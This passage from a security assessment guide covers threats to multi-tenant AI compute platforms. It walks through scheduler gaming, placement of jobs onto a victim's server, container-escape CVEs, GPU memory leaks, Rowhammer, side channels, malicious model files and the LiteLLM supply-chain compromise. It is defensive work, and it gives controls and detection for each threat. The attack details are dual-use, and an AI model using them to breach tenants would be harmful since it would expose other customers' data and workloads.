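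Even with a good login, Ray doesn't isolate tenants' jobs from each other within a cluster, so Ray's *Security* page advises separate clusters for work that needs isolation. Separate clusters can leave capacity unused, because idle machines in one tenant's cluster can't help another tenant until the operator moves them. But a miner who held one of the invented platform's servers for seven months would use up about $80,000 of accelerator time.

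### Taking more than a fair share

A tenant with a valid account may try to take more resources than other tenants get. To prevent this, the operator must define a fair share, which is difficult when some jobs mostly need memory and others mostly need processors.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi et al., 2011) proposes scheduling by each user's dominant share, which is the largest fraction the user holds of any one resource. Someone with 10% of the processors and 30% of the memory has a dominant share of 30%. The scheduler repeatedly picks the user with the lowest dominant share and runs that user's next task, as long as it fits.

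The paper's example is a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory. (Its users A and B are not the tenants of the invented platform.) Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes, and each of B's needs 3 CPUs and 1 gigabyte. One task gives A 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. One task gives B 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is CPUs. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, equal dominant shares mean that

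$$\frac{4x}{18} = \frac{3y}{9}, \quad \text{so} \quad y = \frac{2x}{3}.$$

The CPUs run out when *x* + 3*y* = 9, which gives *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. A then holds 12 of the 18 gigabytes and B holds 6 of the 9 CPUs, so each has a dominant share of 2/3.

Now suppose B claims to need 4 CPUs per task instead of 3. Each task now adds 4/9 to B's dominant share, so B is scheduled less often. After one task for B and two for A, the shares are equal, but only 3 CPUs are left and B's next task requests 4, so B runs one task instead of two. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that the method is strategy-proof, meaning users can't get more useful work done by lying about what their tasks need.

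This result applies only to users who want to gain something. Suppose B reports its CPU needs honestly but claims 4 gigabytes of memory per task instead of 1. B's dominant resource is still CPUs, and B still gets its two tasks. But the false claim ties up 6 extra gigabytes, so A can run only two tasks instead of three. Dominant resource fairness deters a greedy tenant, but a rival who wants to slow A down can still do so without completing fewer tasks itself.

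Comparing dominant shares doesn't stop false priority labels either. Operators often deliberately give some users or kinds of work a larger share, and the scheduler adjusts for this before comparing. If tenants can choose their own labels, they can claim a larger share than the operator intended, even when the scheduler calculates correctly.

A tenant can also get more resources by opening extra accounts, since the scheduler divides resources among accounts and has no way to identify who controls them. If tenants B, C and D of the invented platform all want as many accelerators as they can get, and the scheduler splits 256 evenly among them, each gets about 85. If C then opens a second account, there are four equal shares of 64. C gets two of them, or 128 accelerators, while B and D get 64 each. C's extra 43 or so accelerators are worth about $85 per hour.

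Ghodsi and colleagues describe two cases of users gaming a scheduler. At Yahoo, a data-processing cluster had separate slots for the two phases of a job, called "map" and "reduce". One user noticed that the map slots were crowded and wrote his jobs to do the map work in reduce slots. A large search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, and found that users were adding infinite loops to their code to raise their utilisation. Neither trick required hacking skill. An operator who rewards high accelerator utilisation today should expect users to do the same.

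A tenant may also try to change the records that determine its share. In Slurm, a coordinator manages the members and limits of an account, as a team leader at tenant B might. Wickberg, SchedMD's technology chief, announced a fix in 2025 for a bug that let a coordinator promote a user to administrator. Administrators can change anyone's limits, so a coordinator's login may be more useful to a thief than an ordinary user's. The September 2026 fixes addressed a similar flaw that let operators, who have some administrative powers, alter administrators' accounts through the accounting database, according to the changelog in NewReleases' *github SchedMD/slurm slurm-25-05-9-1*.

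Hoarding appears in the logs as a large gap between what a job requested and what it used. Infinite loops are harder to spot because they keep the processors busy, so the operator also needs a measure of progress, such as completed training steps. To detect extra accounts, the operator can look for different names that share payment details, login keys or container images.

A fixed quota for each tenant stops most of this if the operator sets it per customer rather than per account. Google Cloud recommends quotas for Ray clusters on Kubernetes to protect against jobs that exhaust processors or memory. The drawback is idle hardware. If tenant B has a fixed quota of 80 accelerators and uses them half the time, the idle time costs $1,920 per day.

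The usual compromise is to let other tenants borrow capacity that tenant B isn't using until B reclaims it. This recovers most of the loss, but the borrowers' jobs must be able to withstand preemption, and B can interrupt them at any time.

### Starving and evicting other tenants' jobs

Gang scheduling makes large jobs easy to starve. Tenant A's training job needs 96 of the invented platform's 128 servers and, like Reflection's, may have to restart several times a day. Suppose A's job releases its servers during a restart, and tenant C takes one more server in those few minutes. Only 95 are left, so A's job can't start. Unless the scheduler runs smaller jobs on those 95 servers, they sit idle at a cost of $1,520 per hour, while C pays $16 per hour for the one it took.

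This may also happen by accident, so it is hard to prove that someone did it on purpose. Backfilling can make the problem worse. If C gives its job a short time limit, the scheduler may start the job on a server that A is waiting for, because the limit implies that the job will finish without delaying A. Slurm normally stops jobs that exceed their limit, but a scheduler that treats the limit only as an estimate would let the job keep running while A waits.

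An attacker may be able to evict other users' running jobs just by requesting high priority for their own. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a malicious user could do this by creating jobs at the highest priorities, and it recommends quotas that limit who may use each priority.

The damage depends on how often A saves its work. If A writes a checkpoint every hour, an eviction at a random moment destroys an average of half an hour of training, or $768. Five evictions a day would cost $3,840, not counting the time A spends waiting for machines.

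Some flaws have let attackers remove jobs without having any priority. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes one in Ray up to version 2.53.0. Ray blocked some requests from web browsers but not requests to delete, and by default it didn't require a login. Someone on the same network, or a malicious web page that a developer opened, could delete jobs or shut down a model that was serving users. Version 2.54.0 fixed this. Version 2.52.0 already offered tokens, but a cluster that had upgraded without turning them on was still vulnerable, so an assessor should record both the version and the setting.

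An attacker can also disable the scheduler. Volcano is a Kubernetes scheduler that adds gang scheduling and fair shares for large batch jobs. In April 2025, its developers disclosed CVE-2025-32777, a flaw involving add-on services that Volcano can consult when it places jobs. An attacker who had taken over such a service could send an endless reply, which would fill the scheduler's memory until it froze or crashed. Jobs already running can continue after a crash, but new ones can't start. Tenant A might not notice until its next restart, perhaps a few hours later.

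The operator should record every eviction, including which job lost its machines and which job got them. If the same account benefits repeatedly, or often takes machines just after a particular tenant's job has failed, the operator should investigate. A sudden rise in high-priority requests is also suspicious, as is any cancellation by an account that neither owns the job nor runs the platform.

Restricting who may use each priority class is the control with the least overhead. It leaves no machines idle, although a tenant with a real emergency may have to wait for someone to approve the request. A minimum running time before the scheduler may evict a job also adds little overhead, and it limits how often anyone can disrupt another tenant's work.

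Keeping A's 96 servers reserved during restarts stops other tenants from taking them. Each hour of downtime then costs $1,536, but a typical restart should take minutes. A reservation doesn't help if one of the 96 servers breaks, because A then has 95 again. Two spare servers would cover most such failures for $32 per hour, or 1.6% of the platform's total cost. That seems well worth paying when one job uses three quarters of the machines.

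### Steering a job onto a victim's machine

An attacker may care more about which machine they get than how many. Sharing a server with the victim is harmless in itself, but it is often the first step towards reading the victim's data through the shared hardware.

Customers of a public cloud can't usually choose which physical machine they get, but researchers have found ways to share one with a chosen victim, mostly by starting many small virtual machines and testing which of them are on the victim's hardware. Ristenpart and colleagues did this on Amazon's cloud in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), and found that a few dollars bought a 40% chance of landing on the victim's server. Starting the attacking virtual machines soon after the victim's helped, because the cloud tended to place new ones close together.

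Cloud companies later changed their networks, which defeated some of these methods. Varadarajan and colleagues tried again with Amazon, Google and Microsoft in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (2015). They developed new tests for shared hardware and found that an attacker's success rate could be ten times higher than under a placement policy designed for security. In *Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Zhao and colleagues studied Google's Cloud Run service, which starts and stops customers' programs on demand. Their method always reached at least one of the victim's running copies, and between 61% and 100% of them depending on the data centre.

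None of these studies measured AI training clusters, and their percentages don't apply to them. A large training job usually fills whole servers, so there may be no room for another user's job on the same servers. Small fine-tuning jobs and served models are more exposed, because they often leave some of a server's accelerators free for other users.

A private platform can also be much easier to attack than a public cloud. Slurm and Kubernetes both let users name the machines they want, and by default Slurm also shows users where other people's jobs are running. On a platform with those settings, tenant C could look up tenant B's machine and request a place on it, without having to run tests to find it.

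Preventing tenants from choosing their machine helps only a little on a small platform. Suppose B has one job on one of the 32 servers that it shares with C and D, every server has a free accelerator, and the scheduler picks among them at random. Each job C submits has a 1 in 32 chance of landing on B's server. After 73 attempts, C has a 90% chance of having landed there at least once. If each attempt takes a minute on one accelerator, all 73 cost less than $2.50 in total. C would still have to recognise the right server, which is harder if the scheduler hides other tenants' jobs.

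An attacker who does this leaves a recognisable pattern of many tiny jobs from one account that end almost at once on different machines, followed by one that keeps running. Requests for machines by name are also worth checking, as are jobs that regularly start just after a particular tenant's. Honest users sometimes name machines too, for example to avoid one that keeps failing, so such a request is only a reason to look further.

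The reliable control is to give each tenant whole servers. On the invented platform, this can be cheaper than operators tend to assume. If the scheduler packs each tenant's jobs tightly, each tenant has at most one partly empty server, with up to seven idle accelerators. For tenants B, C and D together, that is at most 21 idle accelerators, costing $42 per hour, or about 2% of the platform's total cost. The real figure will be higher because jobs end at different times and leave gaps, but the operator can measure it before deciding. On a small platform with dozens of tenants who each need one accelerator, the same rule could leave most of the hardware idle.

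The operator also has to enforce the rule where users can't override it. In Kubernetes, operators often dedicate servers by marking them with a "taint", which blocks any job that doesn't declare that it tolerates the taint. But users write that declaration themselves, so unless the operator also restricts who may use it, tenant C can add one line to its request and run its job on a server meant only for tenant B.

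## Keeping tenants apart on shared servers and accelerators

If tenant C's job does land on tenant B's server, the harm it can do depends on which parts of the machine the two jobs share. Operators can divide a machine between tenants in several ways, each of which leaves some parts shared. Most published attacks between tenants go through one of those shared parts.

### Ways to share a machine

Containers are the cheapest way to keep tenants apart, but all the containers on a server share one operating system, and those that use accelerators also share the accelerator driver. Each virtual machine has its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the server's processors and memory among the virtual machines, and the operator can assign one or more whole accelerators to each.

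Tenants can also share a single accelerator. NVIDIA's GPUs do this by default through time-slicing, in which programs take short turns using the whole chip, as Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*. This wastes capacity when a program needs only part of the chip, so NVIDIA also offers the Multi-Process Service (MPS), which runs several programs at the same time.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, is a stricter method that splits one accelerator into up to seven partitions. According to *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, each partition gets its own computing units, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels.

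The operator can also give each tenant whole servers, so that tenants meet only on the network and in shared services.

| Method | Separate for each tenant | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | View of files and processes | Operating system, accelerator driver, server hardware |
| Virtual machines | Operating system | Hypervisor, server hardware |
| Time-slicing | Turns on the accelerator | The accelerator's computing units, caches and memory chips |
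| MIG | Computing units, cache slices, memory channels | Connection to the server's main processor, and the driver if tenants use containers |
| Whole servers | Everything inside the server | Network, storage, scheduler, management plane |

Operators often combine these methods, for example by giving each tenant a MIG partition inside a container. An assessor should then ask what happens if the weaker one fails. Someone who breaks out of the container and takes over the operating system also controls the driver, so the hardware partitions no longer protect other tenants from them.

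### Container escape

A container can't use an accelerator by default. On most platforms with NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the two by running setup programs with high privileges while the container starts. The tenant supplies the container image, so if anything in the image can influence those programs, the tenant's code may run outside the container.

This has happened repeatedly. In September 2024, NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of its Container Toolkit to fix CVE-2024-0132, which affected versions up to 1.16.1. The flaw let a specially built image reach the server's file system by changing something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. The fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA issued another in version 1.17.4, under CVE-2025-23359.

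*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a later vulnerability, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container gain full root access to the server with a three-line exploit. The cause was a subtle misconfiguration in how the toolkit handled "hooks", the setup programs that run as a container starts. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as vulnerable, along with versions up to 25.3.0 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 fix the flaw.

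The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA warned in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that it could lead to data tampering, leaks and denial of service as well as higher privileges. The US agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 18 July 2025, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*. That was only days after disclosure, so it is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

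An operator who installed the first fix in September 2024 would have needed two more updates within a year. The assessor should therefore record the toolkit version on every server, including any that were out of service during the last update, and compare it with NVIDIA's current advisories. Running each tenant's containers inside that tenant's own virtual machine also helps. An attacker who escapes a container then reaches an operating system that only the same tenant uses, and needs a hypervisor flaw as well to go further.

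### Crossing through shared services

A tenant may be able to reach other tenants' data without breaking out of its container. In 2024, Wiz's researchers tested three AI services as ordinary customers and, on each one, gained access that could have exposed other customers' data.

Wiz researchers uploaded a model file to Hugging Face, which hosts and runs models for its users, and the file ran their code when the service loaded it. They then queried the cloud provider's internal metadata service from inside the container to get the identity of the underlying server, which they used to gain wider access to the Kubernetes cluster. Hugging Face fixed the problems before Wiz published its findings.

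Replicate runs models that customers package as containers. The researchers' container shared a network connection with a neighbouring program that communicated with a central queue of many customers' requests. The researchers could have read or changed other customers' prompts and results by inserting their own commands into that connection. Replicate then encrypted its internal traffic and restricted what model containers may do on the network.

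Researchers broke into SAP AI Core through a training job. The job's settings let them take on the identity of the network filter, which the filter's own rules exempted. The job could then reach internal services, including shared file storage that required no login and an old management program that gave control of the whole cluster. SAP had fixed the flaws by May 2024, two months before the findings came out.

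None of these attacks used a flaw in an accelerator, and MIG would not have stopped any of them. Giving each customer whole servers would have provided limited protection, because the researchers crossed between tenants through a cluster identity, a queue and a file store, which customers can share even when their servers are separate. An assessor can approximate this test with little effort by starting a job as tenant B and listing every internal address the job can reach. Each address that B doesn't need is a finding, even if no one knows how to exploit it.

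### Data left behind in accelerator memory

When one program finishes with a piece of memory and another receives it, the old contents may still be there. Operating systems clear ordinary memory before reassigning it, but some accelerators did not clear local memory, a small, fast region on the chip that programs use as a scratchpad.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), from Trail of Bits, reported a flaw, CVE-2023-4969, in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination, but not NVIDIA. The flaw lets an attacker's program read data that another program has just left in the GPU's local memory. In the demonstration, a victim chatted with a language model, and the attacker reconstructed the model's answers from another process or container.

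SC Media reported that an attacker could recover about 5.5 megabytes each time a GPU program ran on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, or about 181 megabytes per question to the model. The reconstruction was good but imperfect. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* describes a case in which the attacker got "Facebook" where the model had written another company's name.

The vendors' fixes varied. AMD announced a new driver mode that clears the memory and stops programs from running side by side, but an administrator has to turn it on. Operators with AMD accelerators should therefore check the setting on each server, not just the driver version. Tenants can also clear the memory at the end of their own GPU programs. This is laborious because they must change every program that uses local memory, then confirm that the compiler hasn't removed the clearing instructions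 as unnecessary.

Time-slicing makes leftover data easy to collect, because the attacker's turn can come right after the victim's. Leftover data is also a risk when each tenant has a whole server. If the operator reassigns a server from tenant B to tenant C, C receives anything B left in accelerator memory or on the local disks unless somebody clears it first.

### Induced bit flips

Tenants who share memory chips can also corrupt each other's data with Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in one row of a chip by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. Researchers had studied Rowhammer on CPUs for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it also works on a discrete NVIDIA GPU.

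They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of a memory type called GDDR6, and found only eight flips in the four memory banks they attacked. One was enough to ruin a model. Models often store each parameter as a 16-bit number made of a sign *s*, a 5-bit exponent *e* and a 10-bit fraction *m*, with the value

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the parameter by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates every calculation that uses it. Such a flip cut the accuracy of the image model ResNet50 from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect. The attacker couldn't choose which parameter to hit, but across five models, it took an average of eight attempts to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

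The attack needs the victim's data in the same memory bank as the attacker's. That can happen with time-slicing, where both tenants' data stays in memory between turns. The demonstration also relied on a popular memory manager that immediately hands freed memory to the next program. MIG prevents this attack between tenants because it gives each partition separate memory channels.

The usual defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. ECC is off by default on the A6000. When the researchers turned it on, AI workloads ran 3–10% slower and available memory fell by about 6.5%. If the 256 accelerators that tenants B, C and D use had this kind of memory, the slowdown would waste between $15 and $51 per hour.

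ECC seemed sufficient for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four cards of the same generation, compared with GPUHammer's 16. Earlier attacks spent much of their time accessing decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection. The new attack detects when that protection acts and spends far more of the remaining time accessing the rows that cause flips.

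With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. ECC can detect two flips there but not repair them, and three can pass as correct data. On the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused an unrepairable error about once an hour. Each error killed every program on the card and forced a reset. They estimate that this would cause 5.5 hours of downtime per day on a cloud server, where recovery takes around 20 minutes.

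They also gained root access to the server with ECC on. After detecting a double error, the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to use the corrupted data. This method worked only with a hardware protection called the IOMMU switched off, but another, which used a triple flip, worked with it on. Preparation took four days and the attack itself took minutes. The attacker had the whole card to itself in this demonstration, so giving each tenant a separate card wouldn't prevent the attack if their containers share a server.

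The researchers found no flips on the newer cards they tested, or on any with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's data-centre models can also confine an unrepairable error to the program that hit it. An operator with such accelerators can rate the risk as low for now. But the second paper reported about 7,000 times as many flips on the A6000 as the first, and the negative result on HBM may only mean that nobody has found the right pattern yet.

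ECC is still worth turning on for vulnerable cards because it stops the weaker attacks and turns most of the damage into visible crashes. The operator should control the setting, because some clouds let customers switch ECC off and one didn't let the GPUThor researchers switch it on. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a useful warning, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

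### Side channels between tenants

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, that reveals secret data. An attacker who shares hardware with a victim can time the attacker's own work and infer from small delays what the victim is doing.

With time-slicing, the delays are easy to measure. In the attack by Kim and colleagues, the attacker runs an empty loop that lasts slightly longer than one turn. The loop waits during the victim's turn, so the extra time shows how long the victim used the chip. Repeating this many times gives a pattern of turn lengths that differs between models. The researchers could tell which of 20 image models a victim was training with an F1 score of about 94%. (The F1 score combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.) When the number of other programs on the GPU varied a lot, the score fell to about 50% in the worst case. Switching to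 MPS didn't remove the signal.

Gu and colleagues found that one such channel remains on the H100 and H200 despite MIG, which was supposed to close these channels, at least in the cache. A language model's answer involves thousands of small GPU programs, and starting each one triggers a memory barrier, which forces earlier memory accesses to finish in order. The barrier slightly delays certain reads in every partition, including the attacker's. The researchers used these delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 94%. For one small model, they also determined the exact length of answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97% of the time.

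That precision depends on the victim handling one request at a time. If the server processes requests in batches, the attacker sees a mix of lengths and can't match them to prompts. The A100 and A30 leak less because starting a GPU program on them doesn't trigger a barrier. None of the drivers the researchers tried, up to July 2025, made a difference.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more channels across MIG partitions, this time on the GH200, which joins a GPU and a main processor in one module. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each block of the main processor's memory, and a driver moves busy blocks closer to the GPU. All partitions share the counters and the driver. An attacker could again identify the neighbour's language model and estimate how many tokens it processed, with an average error of about five. NVIDIA told the researchers that it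 doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink.

NVIDIA is right that these attacks leak only coarse information. They reveal which model another tenant runs and roughly how much text goes in and out, but not the text or the model's parameters. This does little harm to most tenants, but it matters more if the choice of model is secret or the length of an answer reveals its topic.

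The same channels are more dangerous when the attacker has a helper on the victim's side, such as a malicious library in the victim's job. The helper can deliberately create delays that encode data, forming a covert channel that works even if the job's internet access is blocked. On the GH200, the fastest version carried 15,500 bits per second, about 5% of them wrong. At that rate, Tenant A's parameters would take 13 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a sixtieth of a second.

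Virtual machines don't close every channel either. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked one virtual machine from another when both used parts of the same NVIDIA GPU. They exploited the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recently used memory addresses.

Tenants who each have a whole accelerator can still leak information to one another through shared hardware. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) measured leaks between GPUs over NVLink, including leaks between virtual machines on Google Cloud. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a channel between separate GPUs in one server, through the controller for the server's ordinary memory. Activity on one GPU delayed the attacker's measurements on another by 381 nanoseconds when both used the same controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different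 ones. On a server with two main processors, each with its own memory controller, the operator can therefore block this channel just by placing tenants who don't trust each other on GPUs attached to different processors.

Tenants can reduce the signal themselves, for example by merging many small GPU programs into a few long ones, as Gu and colleagues suggest. But this takes a lot of engineering, particularly when the small programs come from closed libraries, so it is usually cheaper not to share the accelerator.

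### What ETSI requires

ETSI's 2026 specification requires a platform to isolate accelerator resources. Each tenant must have exclusive use of the resources allotted to it and may not get more than its configured quota. Only a restricted group may have access, and if tenants reach accelerators over a network, the platform must be able to separate their traffic.

ETSI recommends, but does not require, hardware-based isolation and protecting the connection between the main processor and the accelerator. It explains hardware-based isolation as giving a tenant exclusive computing and memory resources instead of having tenants take turns, so MIG fits the description and time-slicing doesn't. A platform that relies on time-slicing can still meet the mandatory clauses if its software keeps tenants out of each other's memory and enforces the quotas.

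ETSI prints the clauses on exclusive use and quotas under the label "EXAMPLE 1", so a supplier might argue that they are not binding. A customer who wants these clauses should copy them into the contract as requirements.

The customer should also name the acceptable sharing methods there, because the term "hardware-based isolation" is too broad. For example, MIG on an H100 gives each tenant exclusive resources, but a tenant can still detect what a neighbour is running. ETSI says it should be difficult for tenants even to infer that others exist.

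### Who may share on the invented platform

Tenant A doesn't share servers with any other tenant. Its job already fills 96 servers, so isolating it requires no extra servers, and its parameters are probably the most valuable asset on the platform.

Tenant D should also have its own servers. Its gateway faces the internet, so its servers are the most likely place for an outsider to break in, and B and C shouldn't share them. D also handles prompts from the public, and the side channels above work best against language models that are answering requests.

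The case for sharing is strongest with B and C, which both fine-tune models and have no public users. Suppose that B needs 77 accelerators, C needs 59 and D needs 110. With whole servers for each, they occupy all 32 servers:

| Tenant | Accelerators needed | Servers | Idle accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 77 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 59 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 110 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 246 | 32 | 10 |

The ten idle accelerators cost $20 per hour, about 1% of the platform's total cost. If B and C shared one server, their 136 accelerators would fit exactly on 17 servers instead of 18, freeing a server worth $16 per hour, or $384 per day.

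B and C should still stay apart. On a shared server, a container escape would give C's intruder control of B's jobs and any credentials they hold. The toolkit had three flaws that allowed such escapes in under a year. Virtual machines would reduce this risk considerably, but the operator would have to set them up and maintain them to save less than 1% of the cost. If B and C were teams at the same company and already had access to each other's data, sharing would be fine.

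The operator can recover much of the cost by sharing accelerators within a tenant. Suppose 12 of B's developers each hold a whole accelerator for experiments that need only a quarter of one. With MIG, the experiments would fit on three accelerators, which saves $18 per hour. The leaks between partitions hardly matter because the developers work for the same tenant.

Tenants can still borrow each other's idle capacity, but only as whole servers. Before each handover, the operator should restart the server and clear its accelerator memory and local disks. The operator should also check which accelerators have direct links to each other. On the invented platform, these links stay inside each server, but in some systems they connect all the servers in a rack. In that case, the operator should hand over all the linked servers together.

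A university with 40 research groups that each need one accelerator should give each group a virtual machine with a whole accelerator, and place groups that distrust each other on different sides of a server. This would take five servers. Giving each group its own server would take 40 and leave 280 accelerators idle, at a cost of $560 per hour. Groups on shared servers might still learn a little about each other's work from timing, which most universities can accept. Any group that can't should pay for its own server.

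## Untrusted software, model files and firmware

Separating tenants doesn't help much if they all load the same malicious library, or if someone altered a server's firmware before delivery. (Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device.) In the drawing of the invented platform, both threats would cross the boundary between suppliers and the platform.

Everything that crosses this boundary needs someone to check it at a set time. The operator and the tenants could divide the work like this:

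| What comes in | Who brings it in | Who checks it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | Tenants' developers | The tenant when it builds the image, and the operator before the scheduler accepts it |
| Python packages | Tenants' install tools, often automatically | The tenant when it changes the list of approved versions, and the install tool every time |
| Model files | Tenants | The tenant before the first load |
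| Drivers | The operator | The operator, on one test server before the rest |
| Firmware | The operator or the server's maker | The operator before each update, and the hardware at each start |
| Spare parts | Technicians and suppliers | The operator before the part joins the platform |

Packages tend to get the least attention. A single install command can fetch dozens, because packages depend on other packages, and the developer may never have heard of most of them.

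### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. To rebuild the objects, Python follows instructions in the file, some of which call functions named there. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands, so loading the file runs the attacker's code. This weakness is called unsafe deserialisation, and some inference servers also have it in the messages they exchange. An attacker could target a training job in the same way by replacing its checkpoint.

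PyTorch uses pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved file is a ZIP archive that normally holds the parameters as raw data in one folder and the pickle instructions in a separate file. Only the instructions can run code, and they are usually a tiny part of the archive.

PyTorch's main defence is an option called `weights_only`, which has been the default since version 2.6. It replaces Python's normal pickle reader with a stricter one that can't import anything while it reads. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the stricter reader checks each function or type against a fixed list of little more than what it needs to rebuild a model's parameters. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error.

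Developers can easily turn this protection off, and the error message lists doing so as the first of two ways to continue. The message warns that this can run arbitrary code and that they should trust the source, but a developer with a deadline may not check. An assessor can search tenants' code for `weights_only=False` and check whether anyone has set the environment variable that turns the restriction off by default.

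The `weights_only` restriction has also failed. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) describes CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw that let a model file run code even with `weights_only` on. It affected every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6.0. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a later conference talk by Zhou and Song, almost certainly covers the same flaw.

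The researchers exploited TorchScript, a format that stores a model together with a program for running it. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), PyTorch passed such files to a separate engine with more than 2,000 built-in operations, which the restriction didn't cover. Two of these operations could read and write any file. An attacker who can write any file can usually run code, for example by replacing a program the machine will start later. They confirmed the attack on vLLM, a widely used inference server, and on Hugging Face's Transformers library.

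Another flaw in the stricter reader was disclosed in January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the reader didn't properly check some instructions, or whether the amount of data in a file matched what the file declared. A malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed this. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 30 January, days after disclosure, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* (2026) reports another attack that used TorchScript to reach a memory flaw despite the stricter reader. PyTorch's documentation warns that memory corruption may still be possible with this reader, and that it doesn't protect against denial of service.

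Avoiding pickle altogether is therefore safer. A file in Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions for the loading program to follow. It starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of parameters, and the rest is raw numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory.

Safetensors doesn't stop someone from altering a model's parameters to change what the model does. Some models also come with their own Python code, which is dangerous whatever format the parameters use. And because Safetensors stores only blocks of numbers, developers often still use pickle for other parts of a training checkpoint.

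Scanners that look for dangerous functions in model files are useful, but a clean result doesn't prove that a file is safe. PyTorch has a tool that reports any functions in a checkpoint that aren't on the approved list. It doesn't run the file, so it misses types that the file builds only during loading. A scanner that reads only the pickle instructions could also miss an attack through TorchScript.

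Scanners that look for known flaws in installed software depend on accurate databases. OSV's record of the January flaw lists the affected package as "pytorch", but the package that people install is called "torch". A scanner that relied on this record alone could miss the flaw.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages.

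LiteLLM's build process used Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, and attackers had already compromised Trivy. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromise exposed a token that allowed the attackers to publish packages. Datadog Security Labs traces the attack to a campaign called TeamPCP, which also attacked telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days later.

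The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, then sent what it found to a server with a name similar to LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run even when a program never used LiteLLM.

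LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the site and published a timeline. To be safe, an assessor looking for affected machines should use the longest window in LiteLLM's advice, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs per week, or roughly 1,700 per minute, so about 260,000 would be expected during the exposure. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs took whatever version was newest. There must have been fewer victims than downloads, since automated build systems often download the same package many times.

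Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that people discovered the malware because a bug made it start processes endlessly until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image weren't affected because it pins its dependencies (installs exact versions from a list). PyPI recommends a lock file, which also records a checksum, or hash, for each package. This is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a lock file, because it records only names and versions.

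PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the install tool ignore packages published in the last few days. The malicious telnyx packages were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, well within a three-day cooldown.

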